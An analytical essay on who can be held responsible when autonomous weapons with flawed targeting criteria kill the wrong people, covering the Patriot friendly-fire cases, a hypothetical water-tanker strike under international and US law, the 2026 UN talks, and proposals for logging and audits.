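The Ministry of Defence says the American army's cooperation helped it form an accurate picture of how the Tornado was lost. The ministry's board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American personnel. An expendable drone that attacks without a radio link would leave investigators far less evidence.

| Evidence | In the Tornado inquiry | After an attack by an expendable drone |
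|---|---|---|
| What the sensor measured and how the software classified it | The radar symbol, the flight path and the unanswered query | Lost in the explosion unless the drone sent it elsewhere first |
| Software and settings in use | The broad criteria and the missing Mode 1 codes | Copies held by the army or the maker, if they kept them |
| Evidence from the target | Data recorder, wreckage and ejection seats | Whatever survives, often on land the attacker does not control |
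| Witnesses | Patriot crew and other military staff | The launch team and bystanders, but no crew at the moment of attack |
| Reasons for the criteria | A general explanation, with nobody named | Only what developers and commanders wrote down |

Having no crew to interview would matter more for some questions than for others. The Vincennes case shows that a recording can be far more reliable than people's memories of what a screen displayed. But a log of the Tornado engagement would not have shown that instructors taught the crew to trust the system, or that nobody had trained them to spot false alarms.

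People on the spot can also notice a fault before it kills anyone and, if the weapon has a crew, warn them. CBS-11 News (2004) investigated the F/A-18 shooting while the Army's inquiry was still secret. Its reporter Robert Riggs, who had spent the war with a Patriot battery, described friendly aircraft appearing on the radars as incoming missiles. In a press account in the AI Incident Database, he recalls a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's maker, bursting into a command post and shouting "Don't shoot!"

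Some of this gap already exists in weapons with crews. Hawley argues that an automated system operated by a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A crew that always accepts the computer's classification can describe its training, but can add little about why the computer classified the target as it did.

Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that an error like the Patriot's can now lie in training data and model weights. With a written criterion, an investigator can tighten the limits on paper and check whether the Tornado would still have matched. To run this check on a learned detector, investigators also need the raw sensor data and the exact version of the weights, so that they can rerun the strike and then change one thing at a time. From a stored score of 0.93, they could tell that the detector fired above its threshold, but not whether it would have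 done so without, say, the canvas cover on the lorry. Proposed logging duties differ in how much of this armies would have to keep.

### What civilian victims could learn

White's family waited more than 20 months for an official account of his death, and the published summary did not explain why the system had misidentified his aircraft as a missile. This happened even though the family was American, White was a naval officer, and nobody disputed that his death was a mistake. His father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young operators responsible.

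Friendly-fire inquiries begin from the agreed fact that the weapon hit the wrong target, but inquiries into civilian deaths would usually lack that starting point. When a strike kills a man on a road, the army may insist that he was a fighter, and then it has no admitted error to investigate. This probably distorts what the public knows about bad targeting criteria. The best-documented example is the death of two RAF officers, although criteria that match civilians may have killed many more people.

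A family can collect fragments, photographs and witnesses' accounts, which may establish which weapon struck and when, but the army and its suppliers keep the criteria, settings and test reports. Relatives can go to court, as some did after the Vincennes shooting, but a judge must obtain the same records. Public attention may not reveal the cause either. After a more recent friendly-fire shootdown over Kuwait, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* warned that the public might never learn whether software, people or both were at fault.

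The victims' government may be able to do more, especially if it controls the place where the weapon fell. It can recover the electronics and have specialists examine them, as Ukraine did with the Zaporizhzhia drones. Those specialists might have learned far less if the code had been encrypted.

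## Who can be held responsible for a decision made in code

Investigators who find a bad criterion in a weapon's software still have to work out who should answer for it. In the Patriot case, nobody publicly answered for it. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be fair to blame anyone for such a death, and lawyers disagree about whether a court could convict someone or order a payment. The moral and legal answers can differ, because people can deserve blame without breaking the law, and a state can owe compensation even if none of its soldiers committed a crime.

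### The dispute over a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create responsibility gaps, wrongful harms for which no one can fairly be held responsible. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine's manual describes what it will do, so the operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

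Matthias thought that learning machines break this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. The lift learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works. Matthias concluded that blaming anyone would be unjust, and he did not expect society to give up such machines.

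His argument covers fewer weapons than the paper's title suggests. He says a programmer who writes each instruction controls the machine "in every single detail" and answers for any misbehaviour. On this account, the rule "heavier than 10 kg" leaves no responsibility gap, but a neural network that keeps learning in use does, because even tests cannot fully check it. A detector whose weights are fixed before launch is an intermediate case, since testers can at least measure its errors.

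Another of Matthias's examples shows how much people still decide. The designers of a program that looks for lung cancer chose a threshold that made it very unlikely to miss a tumour but produced more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmer for false alarms if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. But in that case, the people who used it had accepted those false alarms. He replies that a statistic does not rule out a particular error and so cannot settle who is responsible. His reply is more convincing for a late lift than for a weapon, since we commonly blame people for knowingly putting others' lives at risk, even if they could not tell who would die.

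Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses the responsibility gap to argue against the weapons themselves. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it, and that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why the killing happened. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong people and could not foresee what it would learn. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, whose order did not determine what the aircraft did. Punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer.

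Sparrow compares such a machine to a child soldier, who makes choices but is too young to bear full responsibility for them. He concludes that using it would be unfair either to the people it kills or to the officer who takes the blame. He does not apply this conclusion to the weapons of his day, which he likens to long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land in the wrong place. By the same standard, an officer who launches a weapon with a bad target profile would answer for the deaths, because a detector that gives a lorry a score of 0.93 has no more reasons of its own than a shell does.

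Michael Robillard thinks that the responsibility gap rests on a contradiction. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he objects that Sparrow and others imagine a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. In his view, the machine decides nothing and only carries out the choices of the people who made it. He writes that there are "no killer robots, just us" in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), a summary of the argument on an Oxford ethics blog.

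Child soldiers are a difficult case for Robillard because they make decisions without being fully responsible for them. They would matter here only if a weapon had something like a child's mind, and no mine or image detector does. A bigger weakness is the word "us", which doesn't help a court choose which of the hundred people who worked on a weapon to hold responsible. Nissenbaum called this difficulty "many hands".

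Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a responsibility gap appears only if commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He rejects that assumption because even a commander who cannot choose the victim can usually choose not to launch. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for the machines in advance. This would give victims' relatives the name of someone responsible. Sparrow could reply that signing does not help a general foresee a strange match by the software. A general who signs for one particular target profile is better placed because he can find out what it covers first.

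Lukas Filler's 2026 chapter, *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, makes the most practical argument, blaming any gap in responsibility on institutions. He compares a commander to a navy captain who loses her post after a collision that happened while she was asleep. Before authorising a system, commanders should be able to explain when and why it is reliable. Developers answer for foreseeable flaws and biases, operators for judging the situation, commanders for authorising the weapon's use, and states for the legal framework. Filler also distinguishes traceability from accountability. An engagement log can provide traceability, the ability to reconstruct how software reached a result, but accountability requires an institution to name a person who must answer for that result.

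The captain loses her job but does not go to prison, and the families of the drowned sailors receive nothing from her dismissal. Filler also treats a commander's unexamined ignorance as disqualifying, while a criminal defendant may rely on it. Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, agree with Filler on the moral question. They argue that people who harm others unknowingly can still deserve blame if they would have noticed the danger had they cared enough about the victims. An inquiry into a drone strike, they add, may find nobody to blame if it considers only what each person knew.

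The evidence favours Robillard and Filler on written rules, and Matthias would agree that the programmer had control. People cannot foresee which lorry a learned detector with fixed weights will wrongly match, but they can estimate how many it will wrongly match and decide whether to use it anyway. Matthias's responsibility gap is most plausible for a weapon that goes on learning after launch, although even then someone chose to launch a weapon that nobody could fully check.

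### The case of the water tanker

An invented case makes the legal position clearer. Suppose a defence ministry wants to destroy enemy fuel trucks and sets the target profile as "tanker lorry with three axles". A company builds a loitering munition to match, and a government lawyer reviews and approves it. Three years later, war breaks out. A commander sends the weapon to a valley where the water mains have failed and three-axle civilian tankers are delivering drinking water. An operator launches it. The weapon finds a water tanker, correctly matches it to the profile, and kills the driver and two people filling buckets.

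This is a specification error, since the software has no bug and the detector correctly recognised a three-axle tanker. The table gives the likely results if nobody realised that the profile covered water tankers. It applies to a state that has joined Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC).

| Who | Main legal test | Knowledge or intent required | Likely result |
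|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | War crime of attacking civilians | Intent, or under the Protocol conscious acceptance of the risk | No conviction |
| Commander | The same crime, or failure to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime | As for the operator, or "knew or should have known" of the subordinate's crime | No conviction, perhaps loss of command |
| Reviewer | Helping someone commit a war crime | The purpose of making the crime easier | No conviction, perhaps discipline for careless work |
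| Programmer | Helping someone commit a war crime | The purpose of making the crime easier | No conviction |
| Company | National product liability law | Often none, but its knowledge can affect its defences | In the United States, probably no payment |
| State | Breach of an international duty by someone acting for it | No general requirement | Probably responsible, but relatives cannot easily enforce it |

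The results change when somebody knows more.

### What the operator and commander had in mind

Paola Gaeta, a law professor at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, told an expert meeting that the International Criminal Court can convict someone of attacking civilians only with proof that they intended the violation or knew with certainty that it would happen (ICRC, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2016). Additional Protocol I sets a lower standard, "wilful" conduct, which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted to include accepting the risk that civilians would be attacked.

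So an operator who thinks "some of these are probably water tankers" and launches anyway might escape conviction at the ICC but be convicted by a national court. An operator who never thought of water tankers did not accept the risk, so he would probably be innocent under both standards. But if he had watched a video feed of people queuing with buckets, a claim that he took the tanker for a fuel truck would be hard to believe.

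In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a report from a Stockholm peace research institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) write that states disagree about whether reckless or negligent behaviour can be "wilful". They expect civilian deaths from autonomous weapons to result more often from a failure to take precautions than from a deliberate attack. However, the treaties on the law of war do not clearly make such a failure a war crime. Under the Rome Statute it can form part of the crime of attacking civilians, but a state that has not copied that crime into its own law may have no basis to prosecute.

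A commander who orders a launch with the required knowledge can commit the same crime as the operator. Commanders can also be liable under the separate doctrine of command responsibility if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a weapon cannot commit one. If the operator is innocent, a commander who never asked what a profile covered is therefore not liable under the doctrine, even though "should have known" seems like the right standard for that commander.

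The commander's legal position changes after the first strike. If villagers report that the weapon hit a water tanker and he orders another launch with the same profile, he accepts the risk of hitting civilians again. If he learns that his operators are continuing the launches without his orders and does nothing, command responsibility can apply too. A unit that gives villagers no way to report such deaths therefore shields its commander from learning facts that could be used to convict him.

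An official who approves a profile for many launches can be more certain that it will cause a wrongful strike than an operator who carries out one of them. Suppose that one in five matching vehicles is a water tanker, and that each launch hits one matching vehicle at random. An operator who knows this accepts a 20% risk of hitting a tanker with each launch. An official who knows it and approves the profile for 20 launches can be about 99% sure that at least one will hit a tanker, because the chance that none will is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The official therefore comes much closer than any operator to meeting the ICC's standard of certainty. A prosecutor would still have to persuade the judges that approving a profile amounts to directing an attack.

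### The reviewer and the programmer

Article 36 of the Protocol places the duty to review weapons on the state and sets no criminal penalty for a lawyer who reviews one badly, though a careless reviewer may face discipline. A reviewer who knew about the water tankers and hid the problem could in theory be an accomplice, but the Rome Statute requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of making the crime easier, and a reviewer who approved the weapon to meet a deadline did not act for that purpose.

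The conditions a reviewer sets can affect the case against a commander. If the approval said "not where civilian tankers operate" and the commander had read it, he would find it hard to deny knowing of the danger. But Boulanin and colleagues warn that the reviewer and the commander's legal adviser may each leave the problem to the other.

The programmer is further from the attack in time and purpose. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, in *Mind the Gap* (2014), asked whether developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes. One obstacle is that a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and a developer may finish the work before any conflict begins. In the tanker case, the programmer wrote the axle rule three years before the war.

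The connection to the conflict is hardest to show if prosecutors treat writing the code as the crime itself. It is easier to show if they treat the later strike as the crime and the code as assistance, since the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that an accomplice may help before the crime takes place. The Rome Statute also lists providing the means for a crime among the forms of help. But a person can be an accomplice only if someone else commits a crime, and in this case neither the operator nor the commander did. The programmer also wanted to help destroy fuel trucks, which are lawful targets.

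Suppose a malicious programmer added water tankers to the profile and told nobody. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, which discusses the work of the legal scholar Neha Jain, points out that the law has long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong. The Rome Statute covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even an innocent one. A prosecutor could argue that the programmer used the operator in this way. The timing of the programmer's work would still leave its connection to a war open to dispute, but a national court might convict him of murder without that connection.

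Carelessness is a much more likely cause of a bad profile than such sabotage. Boulanin and colleagues therefore suggest that if states want to make developers liable, they may need rules for people who do their work long before an attack. The drafters would have to choose a standard of care. Punishing only intent would change little, but punishing every error that kills someone would expose a junior programmer to punishment for accurately copying a ministry's axle rule.

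### Why an approved specification can protect the company

Victims who cannot get anyone convicted may try to sue the manufacturer, which usually has more money than an engineer. In the United States, the contractor defence makes this difficult. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter that crashed off Virginia in 1983. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water pressure.

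The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions are met:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that designing military equipment means balancing safety against fighting power, and that federal law shields the government from lawsuits over such choices. If juries could make contractors pay instead, the contractors would charge the government more. The defence therefore protects the government's choice of design, and it is strongest when the contractor faithfully carried out a wrong choice.

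In the tanker case, the ministry approved a precise specification, "three axles", and the weapon conformed to it. Under American law, the company would have a strong defence unless it knew about the water tankers and did not tell the ministry. If a bug had instead made the software miscount the axles and strike a two-axle lorry, the weapon would not have conformed, and the company would lose this defence. A company may therefore be better protected when its weapon kills the wrong people because of its approved design than when it does so because of a malfunction.

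A learned detector makes the defence less certain. Suppose the ministry had asked only for "a detector that recognises fuel trucks" and the company had chosen the training images. The ministry would have approved the detector's purpose but not the features that matched the water tanker. The Supreme Court gave a similar example, in which an official orders standard helicopters by model number and their hatches happen to open outwards. The government would have no significant interest in that feature. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a federal appeals court added that a rubber stamp does not count as approval. A company could still argue that the ministry tested the detector, saw its false matches and accepted them.

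The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about. The Supreme Court included it so that the defence would not reward manufacturers for hiding risks, but the duty does not require them to look for any. If an engineer writes a memo saying that water tankers will match the profile, the company has to pass on the warning or risk losing the defence. If nobody tests the profile on a water tanker, the company may not know of any danger to report. A ministry can close this loophole by requiring such tests in the contract.

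### The lawsuit over Flight 655

Relatives of foreign civilians killed in combat face a further barrier when they sue. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some of the victims sued the US government and several companies involved in building the Aegis system. They accused the Navy of negligence and the companies of supplying a defective design. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court in California dismissed both claims.

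The court held that judges could examine military decisions, and that harm to civilians was a particular reason for doing so. But the law that allows people to sue the US government for negligence excludes claims arising from combat "in time of war". The court applied this exception even though Congress had not declared war, because American forces were taking part in deliberate hostilities in the Gulf. The exception applied regardless of whether the crew had been careless or the aircraft was civilian.

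The court then extended the reasoning to the manufacturers. It held that the exception exists partly because an armed force owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it directs force against in authorised combat, and that making the companies pay would create such a duty indirectly. The ruling goes further than *Boyle*, because the companies did not need to show that the Navy had approved the particular feature at fault. It also allows a court to end a lawsuit before the relatives can examine the design.

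Relatives of the people at the water tanker would probably lose in the same way in an American court. It would probably not help them that the villagers were not enemies, or that the programmer had three quiet years in which to find the mistake. The passengers on Flight 655 were not enemies either, and their relatives had also complained about a design completed before the attack. *Koohi* interprets American law and binds only federal courts in the western United States, so courts elsewhere may treat manufacturers differently.

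The families of the Iranian victims eventually received money because their government pursued a claim. Iran brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled it in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability. No court decided whether the Navy or the designers of Aegis had done wrong.

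### When the state has to answer

International law can hold the state responsible even if no individual is guilty. As Gaeta explained at the ICRC meeting, state responsibility does not generally require a guilty mind. It is enough that someone acting for the state broke an international rule. The state then owes full reparation, including compensation. Relying on state responsibility is a large advantage in the tanker case because the ministry, the reviewer, the commander and the operator all acted for the same state, so nobody needs to divide the blame among them.

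A state could try to avoid responsibility by pleading force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control. The state has to prove its case, and Gaeta thinks an ordinary malfunction would not be enough. The plea also fails if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk. It would be especially weak here, since the weapon did exactly what the ministry had specified.

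The better defence is that nobody broke a rule. Marko Milanovic, a legal scholar quoted by Talbert and Wolfendale, reads the law of war as implying that mistakenly killing a civilian is not automatically a violation if the attacker respected distinction, proportionality and precaution. The case then depends on what the state could feasibly have checked. For example, someone could have driven a water tanker past the sensor or asked who else in the valley used three-axle lorries.

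Boulanin and colleagues found that experts disagree about whether the duty to take precautions begins with design and procurement or only with military operations. Starting with operations leaves out the period when people made the decisive mistake, and it lets the state point to a commander who had an hour to plan and a weapon that had passed its review. If the duty begins with design, the ministry has to explain what it did during three years of design and procurement. The treaty gives each side some support, because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack" but also requires "constant care" in military operations generally.

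Relatives may receive no money even if the legal claim is strong. States usually bring such claims against each other, and courts generally refuse to hear lawsuits over what another state's armed forces did in war. The villagers' government may not bring a claim if it is weak, is allied with the attacker or cares little about the valley.

### Crootof's war torts

In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon can seriously violate the law of war even when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, and that the state using it should then be liable for a "war tort". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer has to pay, even if no crime took place. Crootof compares the arrival of autonomous weapons with the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured people without anyone intending it and tort law developed in response. In a second article with the same main title,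 from 2022, she proposed that states should also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks, whatever the weapon.

Boulanin and colleagues cite her earlier article among arguments for strict liability, under which a claimant does not have to prove fault. They note that strict liability could encourage states to use autonomous weapons only in restricted, controlled surroundings. Suppose a bad profile will kill 20 civilians and a $1 million test would reveal the error. At $300,000 for each death, the amount the United States agreed to pay for each wage-earner killed on Flight 655, full compensation would be $6 million. If relatives can prove fault in only one case in ten, the state expects to pay $600,000, so a ministry that considers only money will skip the test. Under strict liability, the state expects to pay the full $6 million, so the ministry will run the test.

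The example also raises a moral objection to strict liability, because the ministry runs the test to save money. If the test cost $10 million, the same reasoning would favour skipping it and letting 20 people die. Strict liability therefore cannot replace a ban on attacking civilians or the duty to take precautions. Defenders of strict liability can reply that ministries already weigh the cost of tests, usually without counting the victims' losses.

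Requiring states to pay only for civilian harm from autonomous weapons would give armies a reason to send soldiers instead, even when soldiers would kill more civilians. If an autonomous weapon would hit two civilian vehicles in a valley and soldiers would hit five, the army would save money by sending the soldiers. Crootof's 2022 proposal avoids this by covering civilian harm from every kind of attack, but it would cost states far more, which makes them less likely to agree to it. They would also have to decide who hears claims, how much to pay for a death, and what happens when a state refuses to pay.

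Relatives would still have to prove which army killed the victim. Under the 2016 proposal, they would also have to prove that an autonomous weapon carried out the strike and that the strike seriously violated the law. In the valley this might be easy if fragments of the munition survived, but it would be much harder after a night attack with several armies nearby.

Compensation without proof of fault could also help keep the wrongful decision hidden. A negligence lawsuit gives relatives a reason to demand the target profile, the review and the engineer's memo. Under strict liability they can win without any of these, and the state may pay quickly to avoid disclosing them. Repeated payments for strikes on water tankers might draw an auditor's attention, but only if someone recorded what each strike hit and which profile the weapon used.

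## What rules on weapon software require and what they leave out

An auditor can connect a series of strikes on water tankers only if the army kept a record of each strike and the profile that triggered it. The text on autonomous weapons that governments agreed on in September 2026 does not seem to require armies to keep these records. The text is not binding, although it may become the basis of a treaty.

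### The text of September 2026

The text comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. He presented the result to a preparatory meeting a week after the group adopted it, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The group formally adopted its report on Friday 4 September, but the chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer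 Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day.

Before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch read out its understanding of the definition, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition covers any system that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator doing so, whatever its designers intended. A weapon may fall outside the definition if the people planning an attack have chosen a particular group of targets themselves, such as one enemy formation. It is still covered if they have supplied only a category and the system determines which objects to hit.

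A munition sent to find three-axle tankers therefore falls within the definition. A Patriot battery with an automatic mode probably does too, because the definition depends on what a system can do. Lavender does not, because it produced names for officers to approve.

The expert group (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that the chair revised several times. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains what states had provisionally accepted by then. The table compares that text with what delegates and campaigners reported in September 2026.

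| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | States should limit target types, area, duration and number of attacks, and be able to deactivate the weapon | Still a requirement, with some of the detail gone |
| Self-modification | The weapon should not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | France listed such limits among the missing elements |
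| Changes to software | States should review changes that significantly affect targeting | France and the United States wanted more work on this |
| Bias | States should prevent unintended bias as far as possible, including in data sets | Still in the draft of 3 September |
| Design and development | Developers must take the prohibitions into account | References removed |
| Traceability and explainability | No mention | Added during 2026, then removed |
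| Investigation | States must have effective internal mechanisms for incidents that may break the law | Accountability measures kept, though France wanted more on putting them into practice |
| Recording engagement data | No duty | No duty in the accounts of the chair, France or Human Rights Watch |

Removing design and development from the text matters most when the wrongful choice is in the software, because people make that choice years before anyone uses the weapon. The adopted text still partly covers this earlier period through legal reviews and measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, but it gives programmers and procurement officials little guidance on choosing a proxy.

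A smaller change may have a similar effect. Under the December draft, states should ensure, through testing and training, that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. Another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), gives in den Bosch's reason for weakening this requirement on 3 September, which was that understanding is hard to guarantee. His summary of the final text also requires only that the weapon's use and expected effects "can be understood". On a strict reading, a commander could launch the tanker munition without knowing that it matches water tankers, as long as somebody could have found out.

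The provisions on bias and investigation had gaps even in December. "Unintended bias" covers a detector that accidentally learned to associate young men with fighters, but not the bias an official introduces by deliberately labelling civil defence workers as fighters. The duty to investigate applies to incidents that may involve a violation of the law, so an army that regards the tanker strike as a lawful mistake could conclude that it need not investigate, although only an investigation would show whether someone had ignored a warning about the profile.

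It is less clear what happened to the limits on self-modification. A few hours before adoption, Türkiye was still interpreting a paragraph on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act within limits a person had authorised. A week later, France said that limits on a system changing its own parameters were missing. If ten drones keep learning after launch, each may end up with a different detector, and the explosions will destroy the only copy of each one.

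American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors on the final day, according to the Washington Post's account in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, the Post also reported that the diplomats deleted a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had identified. If this refers to the passage in the December draft, the requirement was weaker than it sounds. It called for a human to assess legal obligations with regard to the effects of target selection, which a commander could do once before launch. A duty to check every target before attack would have ruled out autonomous weapons.

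Losing the word "traceability" is a setback for investigators, but keeping it would not have settled what armies must store. A state might have claimed to comply by recording only a version number. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered three days before adoption, Human Rights Watch asked states to keep the word and leave the details to treaty negotiations.

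### Two more years of talks

In November 2026 the convention's parties met in Geneva for a five-day review conference and gave the expert group two more years. The group is to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to A News. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The talks ended after four in the morning, and Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

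Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies, that these weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

The United States also opposes a binding treaty but wants the technical work to continue. In September it asked for several years of talks, more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states comply with the law. In November, according to a Guardian report relayed by RBC-Ukraine, diplomats accused Russia of deliberately dragging out the talks and said the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected an American proposal to spend five years on the mandate, pointing out that states have negotiated treaties in 15 months.

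The same report lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement. France's position may be less firm, since it had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, and by November reports put support for binding rules at around 100. The International Committee of the Red Cross cites a figure of 163 states, from a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, but the convention needs all 128 parties to agree, so Russia alone can block a protocol.

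Some observers and former officers suggest negotiating a treaty outside the convention, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty could set strict rules on records and audits quickly, because reluctant states would have no veto. But it would not bind states that stayed out, and Russia and the United States have never joined the mine treaty. South Africa, India and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks between forums.

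### American and British directives

Armed forces can also set their own rules. Since January 2023, the US directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, has required realistic testing, as well as senior approval before development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some defensive systems. Engineers must retest the software after changing it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update, which the Pentagon had not released by late September, according to IANS.

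Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), applies to AI throughout the defence ministry and makes senior officers responsible for overseeing its ethical use. It therefore covers software like Lavender, which advises people, while the American directive is about weapons. Neither covers pressure mines, which contain no AI and which the American directive excludes.

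A directive reaches the people who write the software sooner than a treaty would. A ministry can correct a directive that proves unworkable, but it can weaken one just as easily. Neither document gives a foreign court or a bereaved family the right to see a target profile, a test report or the name of the person who approved a threshold.

### Records that would reveal a bad criterion

The rules on mines show that states can accept a duty to keep records. Amended Protocol II (1996) to the 1980 convention requires armies to record where they lay mines and what type of fuze the mines have. After active hostilities end, armies must share much of this information to help protect civilians and clear the mines. An exploded drone leaves nothing to clear, so the reason for recording its target profile would be to find out why it killed the people it did.

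**A documented target profile** would mainly expose specification errors. It would list the conditions for attack, the reasons for choosing them, and what else is known to match them. Whoever filled in the document for the tanker munition would have to say what other vehicles have three axles and a tank. For a learned detector, the document could give the labelling instructions and the error rate for each lookalike, though not the exact features that trigger a match. Writing the document might take a few days for each profile, plus time for any tests on lookalikes. Armies would object that an enemy might obtain it, but they already keep their libraries of enemy radar signals secret.

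**Named approval of thresholds** would show who accepted a given rate of statistical error. The form should state what the threshold means for the mission. An officer can learn very little from "threshold 0.9" but would find it hard to sign "about a third of the vehicles matched on this road will be civilian" without thinking. Signing takes a few minutes, but working out the figure requires test data and an estimate of local traffic.

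Officers can approve a range of settings beforehand, and the software can record any change within it, which answers the objection that nobody can fill in forms while missiles are arriving. A better objection is that officers who fear blame will set thresholds too high. On a warship, such a setting could let through a real missile that kills the crew. Superiors would therefore have to examine missed targets as well as wrongful strikes.

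**Version control** means storing every version of the software and settings and recording which one each weapon carried. It helps investigators find bugs and compare error rates before and after an update. Suppose an army wrongly hits civilian vehicles in one of 30 strikes with the old software and four of ten strikes with the new. If the two versions were equally reliable and used in similar places, there would be only about a 1% chance of at least four of the five mistakes falling among the ten newer strikes. This comparison, which requires version records, would give the army good reason to suspect the update, or to check whether it had sent the new version to busier roads.

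Software companies routinely keep such records, so doing this takes little effort. Units at the front may object to anything that delays an urgent update, but a computer can make the record automatically. A full review of each update would take longer, and France and the United States said the experts had more work to do on such reviews.

Protected engagement logs could help with all three kinds of error because investigators could see what the sensor detected and rerun the software, though they would still need to know what the target really was. Storing the logs would be cheap, since even if each strike produced 150 megabytes of sensor data, 10,000 strikes would fill 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

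Getting the data off an expendable drone is harder. At one megabit per second, sending 150 megabytes takes 20 minutes, and the transmission may give away the drone's position. The drones in the Zaporizhzhia case had no antennas to send data. A reasonable rule would require the full log from launchers and reusable aircraft, and a short message from expendable weapons if they have a working link. The message could be a 20-kilobyte image with the score and threshold, which would take less than a fifth of a second to send at that speed. For weapons without a link, the army could at least save a copy of the software, settings and planned route before launch.

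An army could also make later tampering detectable without publishing its logs. Each day, it would add a long random number to the log, to stop outsiders from guessing the contents, and use a computer to reduce the result to a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single digit. It would then deposit the hash with a court or a neutral state. If somebody later changed a recorded threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, the log would no longer match the deposited hash. This would not catch an officer who entered a false figure before the hash was made, and it could not recover a log that the army had destroyed.

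**Independent auditors** can find specification errors that the army's own tests miss, but only if they write their own list of what the weapon must spare. The testing is also slow. At 50 vehicles a day, the 3,000 error-free trials needed to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 60 days.

States worry that such an audit would reveal secrets. On the last day of the September talks, Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. A national auditor with security clearance would partly address this concern. After the Dhahran attack, GAO staff checked the Patriot's programs without making them public. A national audit works less well in a country whose auditors depend on the defence ministry, where foreign inspectors might be the only independent option.

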